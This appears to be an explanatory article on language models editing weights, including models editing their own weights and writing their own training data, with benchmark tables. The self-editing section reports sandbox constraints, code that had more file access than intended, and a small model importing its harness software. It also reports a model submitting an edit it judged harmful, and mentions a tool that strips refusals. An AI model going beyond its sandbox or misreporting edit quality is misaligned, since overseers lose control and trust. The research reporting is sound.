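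Barry went on to automate Astra's eight-hour search. He wrote the edit as one number $v_j$ per column, so that it adds $(v\cdot h)\,u$ to the hidden state, and set up the choice of $v$ as a linear program, a problem of minimising a cost under linear constraints:

$$\min_v \sum_j|v_j|\quad\text{with}\quad v\cdot h\le-\delta\ \text{on looping tokens},\quad |v\cdot h|\le\varepsilon\ \text{on productive tokens}$$

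The constraints require a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping and almost no push otherwise, with a penalty for each constraint the solution breaks. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to make most of the numbers exactly zero, so the program also chooses which columns to change. After two runs of about a minute each, Barry had an edit that worked as well as Astra's and changed an eighth as many weights. However, he reused the layers and the direction Astra had found. When he computed his own direction from the model's real loops, the MATH-500 score was 47.8% instead of 51.7%.

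Syed collected correct answers that the model had written with thinking off, rewrote them in the format of thinking mode, and used them to train only the weights with the largest gradients. Training on fifty of these answers stopped most of the loops and took two minutes on one GPU, not counting the time the model took to write the answers. Editing only 140 weights raised the score from 15.4% to 39.0% at a limit of 4,096 tokens.

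The position of the trained weights mattered only in small edits. When Syed trained 1,398 weights at random positions, the score barely changed, but training 139,750 random weights, about as many as Astra changed, worked as well as training carefully chosen ones. Changing 0.016% of a model's weights is plenty to fix a fault like this.

Most of the weights in Syed's 1,398-weight edit multiply internal numbers that hardly vary from one token to the next, so changing such a weight adds nearly the same amount to the hidden state at every token. When Syed replaced a similar edit, confined to those weights, with three fixed vectors added to the outputs of the first three layers, the model's accuracy was about the same. So a constant addition to the hidden state can stop many of the loops, whereas Astra's addition depends on the text.

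In Kundu's replication, Claude found a fix at the output end of the network. It rescaled the final normalisation to shrink the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. Halving the scores of two tokens from 2 and 0 to 1 and 0, for example, changes their probabilities from 88% and 12% to 73% and 27%. Raising the temperature setting in the software around a model has the same effect, and the extra randomness helps the model leave a loop. The rescaling alone brought the MATH-500 score to about 21%. Claude also changed the scores of the word "Wait" and of the marker that ends the model's thinking.

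The table compares these remedies on MATH-500. The studies counted answers in slightly different ways, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Remedy | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 131,072 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 48.1% |
| Linear program, with Astra's direction | 16,291 weights in layers 15 and 19 | 51.7% |
| Gradient training | 1,398 weights, mostly in layers 0 to 2 | 45.7% |
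| Claude's best edit | The final normalisation and the scores of two tokens | 58.1% |
| Thinking off | No weights | 44.0–51.7% |

*Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports three more runs of the mathematics task, done to test how reliably Astra produces a good edit. The model's score rose by 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 points. The most successful edit changed 1,023 weights and the least successful changed more than a million, both in layer 23. An editor can evidently stop these loops by changing weights in many different places, just as ROME could insert a fact in nearly any layer, but a single session may still fail to find a good edit.

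### Patching a compiled program

Goedecke thinks a competent researcher would have fixed Qwen the same way Astra did. Comparing hidden states on two sets of texts and suppressing the difference is a known method. Heretic, an open-source tool, uses it to stop models from refusing requests.

Astra did make at least one choice that was better than the obvious one. Wang and colleagues found that the short artificial texts it wrote gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real loops did. This may also explain why Barry's direction scored a little lower. Goedecke's point is mostly about whether Astra is superhuman, but a model can be a useful editor without being superhuman. The API calls for all of Kundu's editing sessions on Qwen and Gemma cost less than $9, so a developer could run hundreds of sessions and keep the best result.

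Goedecke also compares editing weights to patching a compiled program. A compiler translates human-readable source code into instructions a processor can run. Language models can alter those instructions directly, but it is usually better to change the source code and compile it again. A network's closest equivalent to source code is its training data and training program, so he expects models to speed up AI research by improving training.

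The comparison is imperfect because recompiling a program usually takes minutes, while pretraining a large model again takes months. A patch is therefore more valuable to someone who maintains a model than to someone who maintains ordinary software. Fine-tuning reduces this difference, though. Syed's training run took two minutes and didn't require diagnosing the fault, while Astra's search took ten hours.

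Training was not better in every respect. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's scored 6.7%, because the model still thinks at length after Astra's edit. With the full 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's 45.7% in Syed's tests. Syed then added a larger gradient edit at half strength to Astra's, and the combination scored 62.2% while using about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. He chose that strength from three values using MATH-500 itself, so 62.2% is probably slightly too high, but the other reduced strength also beat Astra's edit by more than seven points.

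### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

Takehi and colleagues say that stopping the loops lets Qwen "finish answers it could already work out". With thinking off, the unedited model could already solve nearly half of the problems, which supports their explanation. Edits to Gemma 3, including Claude's, didn't help, and this also supports it, because Gemma seldom loops.

Syed's combined edit complicates this a little, because 62.2% is well above what the unedited model scores with thinking off. Thinking at length evidently helps the model solve some problems it otherwise gets wrong, as long as it eventually stops, and the loops had obscured that benefit. But the edits didn't have to teach the model any mathematics, because its original training had already taught it to reason this way.

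Hu and colleagues looked for improvements beyond looping in 16 sessions, which covered seven benchmarks and two sizes of Qwen3.5. In six of the sessions, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped. The version with 9 billion weights gained at most 3.03 points on any benchmark. One reason is that it had little room to improve at mathematics, where it already scored 97.70%. It had much more room on a set of medical questions, where it started at 34.57%, but the best edit Astra found lowered that score by 1.11 points.

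Editors have added abilities that they could write as a short procedure. The car controller in task 4 had never learned to back up before the ramp, and Astra added that manoeuvre using a separate path of a few units per layer. Mathematical reasoning is much harder to add this way, because nobody knows a short procedure for it.

Tasks such as giving a word's antonym, naming a country's capital or adding seven to a number fall in between. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes direct weight edits that make small models perform one of these tasks without examples in the prompt. Astra's edits to a version of Qwen3.5-0.8B averaged 91.0% across six such tasks. A pretrained model's training data already contained many antonyms and capitals, so an edit like this may mainly determine which existing skill the model uses.

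Some of these edits were also narrow. When the researchers told Astra about only one wording of the question, the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model it edited scored 92.6% on that wording and between 4.7% and 19.0% on three others. When they told Astra about all four wordings, the edited model's average score across them rose from 32.3% to 77.9%.

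## Experiments in which a model edits its own weights

Astra was far more capable than any model it edited, and Takehi and colleagues left self-editing to future work. About two weeks later, Fan and colleagues published the first study of it. They gave four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3.5, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, access to their own weights and asked each one to improve at competition mathematics. Only the largest succeeded. Its best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, almost entirely because it finished more of its answers before running out of tokens.

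### What the model had to work with

Each session starts with a diagnosis, in which the model answers 256 practice problems. It then receives the graded answers and a summary of how many were right, how many ran out of tokens and how many of those ended in repetition. If the model is still thinking when it reaches the token limit, the answer counts as wrong.

On each turn the model writes a few sentences and takes one of three actions. It can run Python code that reads and replaces its weight matrices. It can have the software answer practice problems with the original weights, the edited weights or both, and if it chooses both, the software runs a paired test. It can also request the hidden states that its weights produce on texts it chooses. The last two actions share a limit of 20 "forward passes", each of which is a batch of up to 512 answers or 256 texts. The model can run code up to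 200 times and has between 2.5 and 3.5 hours.

The Python session disables gradients and blocks optimizers. It also rejects any edit that only multiplies a whole matrix by one number, because that would work like a change of temperature. The instructions also forbid the shortcut of making the model stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

Those instructions also contain much of the method. They tell the model to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, find the components responsible, try changes at several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helps on problems that weren't used to choose it. The session also provides four helper functions. One computes the direction between the average hidden states of two groups, and another weakens a direction in a matrix. Together, these two carry out the general recipe that Astra used to stop a small model from looping. The model still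 has to choose the groups, the layer and the strength.

### A small edit at layer 8

In its first complete session, the 27-billion-weight model could use up to 16,384 tokens per answer. It got 61.7% of the diagnostic problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. One of its looping answers repeated the same four sentences to the end, and its hidden states returned to almost the same values every 32 tokens. The model compared this answer with one that had finished, and removed half of the direction between them from ten matrices. The edit helped on ten looping problems the model had picked, but made almost no difference on a broader set of 30, so the model withdrew it.

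The researchers lowered the limit to 4,096 tokens for the next session, which made tests faster. The model now got only 18.8% of the problems right and ran out of tokens on 80.5%, although 96% of the answers it finished were correct. The unfinished answers were too long for the limit, and none of them looped.

The model first edited layers 56 and 48, near the end of the network, where finished and unfinished answers differed most. Most of its tests showed that these edits did harm. It then moved to layer 8, averaged the hidden states of 20 finished answers and 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction $u$ between the two averages. It replaced each of the layer's two output matrices by

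$$W-0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This rank-one edit reduced what layer 8 adds along $u$ by 5% and did not change what earlier layers add. It changed one matrix by 0.6% of its overall size and the other by 0.1%.

The model tested the edit on 20, 30 and then 39 practice problems, with three answers to each, and found accuracy gains of 3.3, 1.1 and 8.5 points. Each test included the problems from the one before, so the tests were not independent. With each problem counted once, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%, and the model submitted the edit.

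Fan and colleagues then tested the edited model on 490 held-out problems, with eight answers to each and the full limit of 16,384 tokens. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%. In 289 cases only the edited model answered correctly, and in 247 cases only the original did. The p-value was 0.038, slightly below the 5% threshold they had set in advance, which means an edit with no effect would do at least this well about 4% of the time. They found that eight of the held-out problems were reworded practice problems, and without those the p-value was 0.045.

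A smaller gain was to be expected here, because the model had used the practice problems to find its edit and because a limit four times as long leaves fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

### Eight sessions with a final check

The researchers then changed the procedure. They let the model compare up to four edits in one batch and instructed it to test the parts of an edit separately. The software withheld 300 practice problems from the model. Once the model had chosen an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 of these problems, with two answers to each. The model then decided whether to submit the edit.

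Fan and colleagues report the first eight sessions of this kind. All eight started from the original weights and differed only in the random seed for the model's replies. The table shows gains over the original model in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Gain in the final check | Decision | Gain on 490 held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Time-step bias raised by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | Submit | 0.5 |
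| 2 | One direction reversed and amplified in layer 63 | 6.6 | Submit | 4.0 |
| 3 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – |
| 4 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – |
| 5 | Log decay rate raised by 0.5 in layer 62 | 0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 6 | Log decay rate lowered by 0.5 in 9 layers | 0.2 | Withdraw | – |
| 7 | None kept | – | Withdraw | – |
| 8 | Time-step bias raised by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | Submit | 6.6 |

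The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to attribute to chance, with p-values below 0.00001. The 95% interval for the gain in session 8 runs from 5.0 to 8.1 points. Two sessions under an earlier version of this procedure ended without a submitted edit. Including those and the two sessions described above, the model completed 12 sessions on its own weights, and three of them produced an edit that significantly improved it.

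The best edit was also the simplest. In 48 of the model's 64 layers, ordinary attention gives way to linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the text in a matrix of fixed size. At every token, the layer multiplies the old summary by a factor $g$ before adding new information:

$$g=\exp\left(-e^{a}\,\ln\left(1+e^{x+b}\right)\right)$$

The layer computes $x$ from the current token, while the log decay rate $a$ and the time-step bias $b$ are weights. Raising $b$ makes $g$ smaller, so the layer forgets faster. For example, if $a$ is 0 and $x+b$ is −4, $g$ is 0.982 and about 16% of the old summary remains after 100 tokens. Adding 0.5 to $b$ lowers $g$ to 0.971, and about 5% remains. In session 8 the model added 0.5 to this bias in every linear-attention layer, on the theory that faster forgetting would keep its long reasoning from getting stuck.

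That theory may be right, but the other sessions give little sign that the model had a settled diagnosis. In session 5 it tried raising the log decay rate, which also speeds up forgetting, and in session 6 it tried lowering the rate, which slows forgetting, though both sessions started from the same weights and the same task. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, warns that an edit that raises a benchmark score may come from search instead of understanding. The edit in session 8 could well be an example. It would be just as useful, but search works only if the tests are good enough to pick out the right candidate.

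The final check was not very reliable. It gave the edits from sessions 1 and 8 the same score, 2.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, although one proved nearly worthless and the other was the best of all. The check also used a limit of 4,096 tokens, while the held-out evaluation used 16,384.

### Finishing more answers

The original model ran out of tokens on 33.6% of the held-out answers. With the edit of session 8 it ran out on 26.1%, and with that of session 2 on 28.8%. Dividing each accuracy by the share of answers that finished gives the accuracy among finished answers:

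| Model | Answers finished | Correct overall | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.4% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Session 2 edit | 71.2% | 61.3% | 86.1% |
| Session 8 edit | 73.9% | 63.8% | 86.3% |

Accuracy among finished answers, shown in the last column, hardly changes. The increase in finished answers would account for about 6.5 of the 6.6 points gained from the session 8 edit, even at the old rate of accuracy. This is still a real improvement, because an edit that simply cut the model's reasoning short would probably have lowered accuracy among finished answers. But there is no sign that the model became better at mathematics in any other way.

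A simpler remedy, budget forcing, might have worked as well. In budget forcing, software stops a model's thinking shortly before the token limit and makes it answer based on its reasoning so far. If the original model's forced answers had been right in one in five of the cases where it ran out of tokens, this would have gained as much as the best edit. Fan and colleagues did not run this comparison.

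The closest evidence is in *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (Yao, 2026), which compares budget forcing with a different weight edit on an 8-billion-weight DeepSeek model. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final hidden state $h$ and that token's row $w$ in the output layer. Yao's edit changes only the row for the end-of-thinking marker, from $w$ to $w+\gamma d$, which raises the marker's score by $\gamma\,(d\cdot h)$. The direction $d$ comes from a formula that separates repetitive reasoning from normal reasoning. The table gives the scores on MATH-500.

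| Token limit | Unedited | Unedited, with forced answers | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 4.6% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| About 2,000 | 21.4% | 64.6% | 66.8% |
| About 4,000 | 42.0% | 73.8% | 67.4% |
| About 8,000 | 60.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Forcing an answer (budget forcing) worked better than the weight edit at the two longer limits, which are closer to those in the self-editing sessions. But the edit saved computation. At the longest limit, the edited model used an average of 1,862 tokens per answer, compared with 4,874 for budget forcing. A weight edit may therefore be worth making even when another remedy is more accurate.

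Fan and colleagues also did not compare their results with fine-tuning on the same practice problems. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, frontier models edited weaker ones, and the edits they completed generally matched fine-tuning. The paper concludes that direct editing added "legibility, not accuracy", meaning that a person could read in the weights what had changed. What the frontier models already knew about the tasks also helped them.

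The held-out evaluation covered only mathematics, so it doesn't test whether the self-edited model lost other abilities. This matters especially for session 8, whose edit makes three quarters of the layers forget faster and could hurt recall of details from much earlier in a long document. The remaining 16 layers use ordinary attention over the whole text, which might limit the damage.

### Whether the gains build up

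Over the eight sessions, the accuracy of what Fan and colleagues call "the model in use" rises from 57.2% to 57.8%, then 61.3% and finally 63.8%. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the 63.8% comes from session 8 alone, not from an accumulation of edits.

The steady rise depends on the order of the sessions. Three edits of different quality will arrive in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. If session 8 had come first, session 1 would later have replaced its edit with a much worse one, because the final check compares an edit with the original model, not with the model in use. In an earlier abstract, Fan and colleagues accurately described "each edit replacing the last", but in the later version they described each edit as "improving on the last".

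Edits might still build on one another. Those of sessions 2 and 8 change different weights, so someone could apply both and measure the result. The self-edited model could also run the next session on itself, which the researchers suggest as future work. Some of its answers still don't finish, so it has room to improve. If every answer finished and accuracy among finished answers stayed at 86%, the overall score would be 86%. But the answers that still don't finish probably belong to harder problems, so the score would stop rising before it reached 86%, and further improvement would require finding some other fault.

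### Why the smaller models failed

The smaller models had the same tools and nearly the same instructions, and many of their answers also hit the token limit. The table shows the results when each model edited itself. The limit was 4,096 tokens per answer in the last row and 16,384 in the others.

| Model | Code runs that failed | Paired tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights | 90% | 0 | Made no edit |
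| 4 billion | 12% | 17 | Withdrew edits that had reduced its score to zero |
| 9 billion | 37% | 18 | Submitted an edit that lowered accuracy from 47.5% to 0% |
| 27 billion | 25% | 5 | Withdrew an edit that made little difference |
| 27 billion, shorter limit | 12% | 15 | Raised accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3% |

The smallest model never tested itself, and at one point described itself as "a text model without actual neural network weights" that it could edit. The 4-billion-weight model ran 17 tests. In each one, the original model solved between 40% and 50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. Despite these results, the model kept adding changes until it had altered 240 matrices and vectors, and it withdrew them only at the end.

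The 9-billion-weight model tested its changes only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal a loss of accuracy. It concluded that the changes had either made things worse or done nothing, and submitted them anyway. Afterwards, it filled every answer with garbled text until it reached the length limit.

Both of these models began by adding random noise of size 0.01 to some of their attention weights. In the 9-billion-weight model's MLP output matrices, the weights typically have a magnitude of about 0.012. If its attention weights are of similar size, the noise was nearly as large as the weights it was added to. The 27-billion-weight model first measured a direction and then removed 5% of it. Fan and colleagues conclude that the larger model mostly added "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself".

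The researchers also say that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale, but one model family and one complete session per size are weak evidence for that. At the limit that all four sizes shared, no model improved itself. The largest model succeeded only after the researchers gave it faster tests and, later, a final check, and the smaller models got neither. A final check might have led the 9-billion-weight model to withdraw its edit, though its handling of its other results suggests it might not have.

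Another possibility is that large networks are easier to improve, whoever edits them. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), random changes to a large pretrained model often produce a version that does better on some task, while in small models such versions are very rare. This evidence is disputed. The paper's method selects the best of many altered models and takes a vote among their answers. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or beat its results on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights, by adding a random bias to the model's output scores. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting.

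Small networks can benefit from direct edits when something else does the editing. Astra's edit greatly helped a model with 0.8 billion weights. Yao used a fixed procedure, without gradients or a language model, to edit the 4- and 9-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5, the same two models that broke when they edited themselves. On a sample of MATH-500 problems with a limit of 1,408 tokens, the smaller model's score rose from 12.8% to 38.4% and the larger model's from 19.2% to 45.6%. So the two models probably failed because they edited poorly, not because their weights could not be improved. Having the 27-billion-weight model edit the 9-billion-weight one would test this directly.

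The largest model's edits also need to be compared with random changes. Astra's session included such a control, and a random direction had much less effect than the measured one. A fair control for the largest model would test as many random changes as the model tested candidates of its own, because the best of 15 attempts can look good by luck.

### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session is hard to interpret, because perhaps no edit would have worked. Fan and colleagues therefore created a fault that they knew an edit could fix. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of layer 30's MLP output matrix with random numbers 200 times as large as the typical weight. The copy then solved no problems. They told the model only that some values in the copy were corrupted, as might happen in a hardware fault.

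In this experiment, an undamaged model repaired a damaged copy of itself. The damaged copy could not have repaired itself, since it could barely write a sentence.

The model first guessed wrongly that the fault lay in the earliest layers, because the hidden states grew from layer to layer, and its edits there didn't help. It then computed the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight for each layer's output matrices. This ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162.3 in the others.

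The model found the right matrix but still treated the damage as widespread. It clipped every weight larger than 15 times the median in that matrix and in 19 matrices from layers 0 to 10. The researchers later tested the parts of this repair separately on 200 held-out problems.

| Version of the model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Undamaged | 58.5% |
| Damaged | 0.0% |
| The model's whole repair | 33.0% |
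| Only the change to the damaged matrix | 55.0% |
| Only the changes to the other 19 matrices | 0.5% |

The unnecessary changes lowered the score by 22 points. Healthy matrices also contain some very large weights, and these evidently matter. The repair changed 158,399 weights in total, at most about 25,000 of them in the 19 healthy matrices, so clipping a tiny fraction of a healthy network's weights was enough to do serious harm. The model could have discovered this by testing the two parts of its repair separately, as the instructions for the later eight sessions required.

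The model never recovered the original values. After clipping, the eight rows still contained noise, and their overall size was about ten times what it had been before the damage. But when the researchers tried weaker damage while preparing the experiment, noise 20 times the size of a typical weight did no measurable harm. Clipping only had to shrink the noise enough that the rest of the network could work despite it.

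The repair also helped on tasks the model had not used to find it. On six sets of problems with images, the damaged copy got 7.3% right, the repaired copy 70.2% and the undamaged model 84.3%. On one set, which asks the model to click on the right part of a screen, the repair raised accuracy from 0% to 89%, compared with 93% for the undamaged model. This is what one would expect if a single fault had disrupted everything the network does.

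The 2-billion-weight model never managed to read any of its damaged copy's weights, and the next two sizes submitted edits that left their copies at zero. The 9-billion-weight model came close to finding the damage. Its code printed the spread of the weights in every MLP output matrix, and the damaged matrix's spread was about eight times as large as any other, but the model didn't mention it.

### Reception, and a repair without a language model

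Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, commented that people might one day cite the study as "a major turning point". Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of the sessions. The best edit would be easy to check, because it adds 0.5 to one known set of weights in a model that anyone can download. Checking how often the model finds such an edit would take many more sessions.

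Yao argues that jobs like these don't need a language model at all. For damaged networks, Yao's fixed procedure computes nearly the same statistic that the 27-billion-weight model arrived at, picks out the most abnormal matrix and clips it. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B, a later model of the same size, attempted the same repairs on two damaged networks. It succeeded in four of five attempts on a network with 50,000 weights and in three of five on an image model with 86 million. The fixed procedure succeeded every time and took less than a second, while the agent took about two minutes.

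Yao then hid six kinds of fault in the image model, with three trials of each, and gave the agent the same ready-made repair tools that the procedure used. The agent chose the right tools in 6 of the 18 trials, and the procedure did so in 15. The procedure failed in all three trials of one fault, a hidden trigger trained into the network.

These results make the repair experiment look less impressive, since a short program can find a fault of this kind. They are weaker evidence about what a language model can do with more time, because Yao's agents had at most three turns per attempt in the first comparison, whereas the repair session lasted 45 turns. Yao also designed the procedure with known kinds of fault in mind, while the model had to think of the statistic itself. Yao acknowledges that the strongest models may still be useful for forming hypotheses about faults that no existing tool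 covers.

The same argument applies to the model's edits of its own weights. Yao's procedure also adjusts the time-step bias of Qwen3.5 models, the weights behind the 6.6-point gain. Now that people know this setting matters, a program can search for its best value. The language model's contribution was to pick the setting out from among 27 billion weights. It did so in two of the eight sessions, though only its change in session 8 produced a clear gain.

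### What the researchers supplied

Fan and colleagues supplied three of the four things a model needs to improve itself this way: computing power, tests, and permission to write to its weights. The tests included practice problems with reference answers, software for paired comparisons and, in the later sessions, the final check. The permission came with software that loaded and ran each edited copy.

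The remaining task was to find the weights worth changing. The model did most of this, with help from the diagnosis, the instructions and the helper functions. It also decided when to submit or withdraw an edit, and its decisions were sensible in most sessions.

In the earlier sessions, the model's code had more access than the researchers had intended and could open other files on the machine, including the undamaged weights. The researchers checked all 573 code runs and found that no model had opened a weight file or a held-out problem, though the smallest model had imported part of the software that ran its session and created an empty folder beside it. For the eight later sessions, they restricted the Python session to its own working folder and the tools they had provided.

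## Experiments in which a model writes its own training data

A model that writes its own training data only has to choose what to learn from, because fine-tuning determines which weights to change.

### How SEAL works

SEAL, the system that Zweiger and colleagues built at MIT, trains a model to make this choice well. Each task pairs a context, such as an encyclopedia passage, with a test, such as a set of questions about it. The model reads the context and writes a self-edit, $SE$, which consists of study notes and sometimes settings for the training run. An inner loop then fine-tunes a copy of the model on the self-edit, turning the weights $\theta$ into

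$$\theta'=\mathrm{SFT}(\theta,SE)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given text. The fine-tuned copy takes the test without seeing the passage. The self-edit gets a reward of 1 if it raised the score and 0 otherwise. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the rewarded ones. The updated model then writes new self-edits for the next round, because those that helped the old version may not help the new one.

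The researchers first tried standard reinforcement learning methods for the outer loop, but training was unstable. They settled on a simpler procedure in which the model writes several self-edits for each passage and then fine-tunes on the best of them. Whether a self-edit works depends on the model's current weights, but the model writes it without access to those weights.

Scoring a self-edit is slow. A program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, but SEAL has to fine-tune and test a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round required 750 training runs (50 passages, five self-edits per passage and three repetitions of each) and took about six hours on two H100s. Scoring is even slower when a model proposes changes to a full training recipe. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) therefore trains on predicted gains and uses a few real runs to calibrate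 the predictions.

### Passages and puzzles

In the first test, Qwen2.5-7B was told to list implications of passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without seeing the passage, after training on one passage at a time or on 200 together.

| Training text | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
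| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and notes from the original model | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped, so most of the gain came from restating the content. In the first column, SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1, a much larger model, is too small to mean much with 974 questions. The lead is clearer in the second column. The benefit of the outer loop fell from 7.3 points to 2.8 when the model had to learn 200 passages at once.

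The wording of the instructions mattered at least as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways instead of listing its implications, it scored 49.4% without reinforcement learning. Two rounds of the outer loop then raised the score to 55.6%.

In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) let a model write these instructions and also choose the training settings. Qwen3-8B reached 45.1% when it could consult a record of earlier successes and failures, but never passed 29% without one. The human instruction to rewrite the passage reached 50.3%. In the first round with the record, the model chose a learning rate so high that the fine-tuned copies answered only 4.4% of the questions. The score rose to 39.5% in the next round, after two similar failures had been added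 to the record.

SEAL's second test used visual puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must infer a rule for transforming a grid of colours from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. Llama-3.2-1B's self-edits consisted only of choices about how to multiply the examples, for instance by rotating or flipping them, and what learning rate and number of passes through the data to use. After the outer loop, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before. The model solved none of the puzzles from the examples in its prompt alone, and a configuration designed by people solved them all. The test covered only 40 self-edits on eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with good settings. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but does not show that it can solve ARC.

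### Older and newer relatives

Researchers had trained models on their own output for several years before SEAL. In Self-Instruct, described in the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model starts from a small set of examples, writes new instructions and responses, and trains on those that pass simple filters. STaR, from 2022, has a model write out its reasoning on problems with known answers, train on the reasoning that reaches the correct answer, and repeat. Self-rewarding models also judge their own answers, so they don't need problems with known answers. This can work because judging an answer is often easier than producing it, but Zweiger and colleagues point out that the model's ability to judge limits it. Unlike these methods, SEAL rewards the training text's effect on the model rather than the text's quality.

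SEAL also borrows from test-time training, in which software briefly fine-tunes a model on the current input and then discards the change. The ARC experiment works this way. Other researchers avoid the training run by building a second network that outputs the weight change. Text-to-LoRA, from 2025, produces an adapter from a written description of a task, and the older MEND converts a gradient into an edit. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), MEND degraded rapidly over 6,000 successive edits to facts.

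SEAL needs questions with reference answers for every passage, which most text doesn't have. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has the passage in its context. Similarly, in Absolute Zero, another 2025 system, one model invents and solves programming problems, and running the code checks its answers. There is no equivalent check for a history passage, so a model that misread it could write a question based on the mistake, learn the wrong answer and grade that answer as correct.

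### What each update erases

Fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting because it reduces the error on the new text without measuring any damage to what the model learned earlier. Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on eight passages in succession and found that its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but did not collapse.

It did collapse in a longer test. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, applied SEAL's procedure to 100 passages in a row and compared it with their own method, SCoL. In SCoL, the model names up to ten of its 28 layers, and training changes only those. Its reward is

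$$r=\text{accuracy on the new passage}-\lambda\times\text{average accuracy lost on earlier passages}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for forgetting. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Just after each update | After all 100 updates |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 28.2 | 28.2 |
| SEAL | 13.7 | 1.3 |
| SCoL, $\lambda=0$ | 34.3 | 14.6 |
| SCoL, $\lambda=1$ | 35.4 | 20.5 |

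Before studying a set of passages, the model could answer more than a quarter of the questions about them. After 100 updates with SEAL, it could answer almost none. Rewarding retention helped a great deal, but even SCoL scored lower than the model did before any updates. Always training the last ten layers retained 20.1%, nearly as much as letting the model choose which layers to train. Letting it choose mainly helped with learning new passages, where the fixed rule scored 28.8%.

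The same researchers cut long documents into segments, trained the model on each segment in turn and then asked it a question about the whole document without putting the document in its context. On documents of up to 32,000 tokens, SCoL scored 42.3%, compared with 38.0% for an unmodified model that had the document in its context. On longer documents, of up to 64,000 tokens, ordinary fine-tuning on successive segments scored 23.0%, below the 29.5% the model scored without seeing the document. These tests used only 40 shorter and 20 longer documents, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

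### Replaying old data

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes replay, which mixes earlier data into the new training, as the most widely adopted defence against forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) measured replay's effect on a model that learned six sets of facts in sequence. When half of each round's material came from earlier rounds, the model kept 84.8% of its recall of the first set after five more updates, compared with 19.3% without replay. Replay slowed the learning of new facts but raised average recall over all six sets from 12.6% to 31.0%. Training on everything at once would have achieved about twice the average recall of replay.

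Replay may even help with the new task. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) found that small models trained with general text mixed in could do as well as if they had up to 1.87 times as much new data.

The drawback is that the old material keeps growing. In the six-set experiment, each old sentence came up about twelve times during the second round but only about twice during the sixth. A developer can replay just a sample of it, and *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) notes that even a small fraction of old data eases forgetting. People who fine-tune an open-weight model usually don't have its pretraining data, but *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that the model can generate similar text as a substitute.

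### Learning from the model's own current answers

Reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, even without replay. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and tested them on others. The table gives their results, in percentage points, for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model. The supervised training used correct answers from a larger Llama model. A negative loss means the model improved slightly.

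| New task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers its current version has just written. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that this keeps the model close to its old behaviour. They measure the distance between the old model $\pi_0$ and the new model $\pi$ on the new task by the KL divergence:

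$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\ln\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

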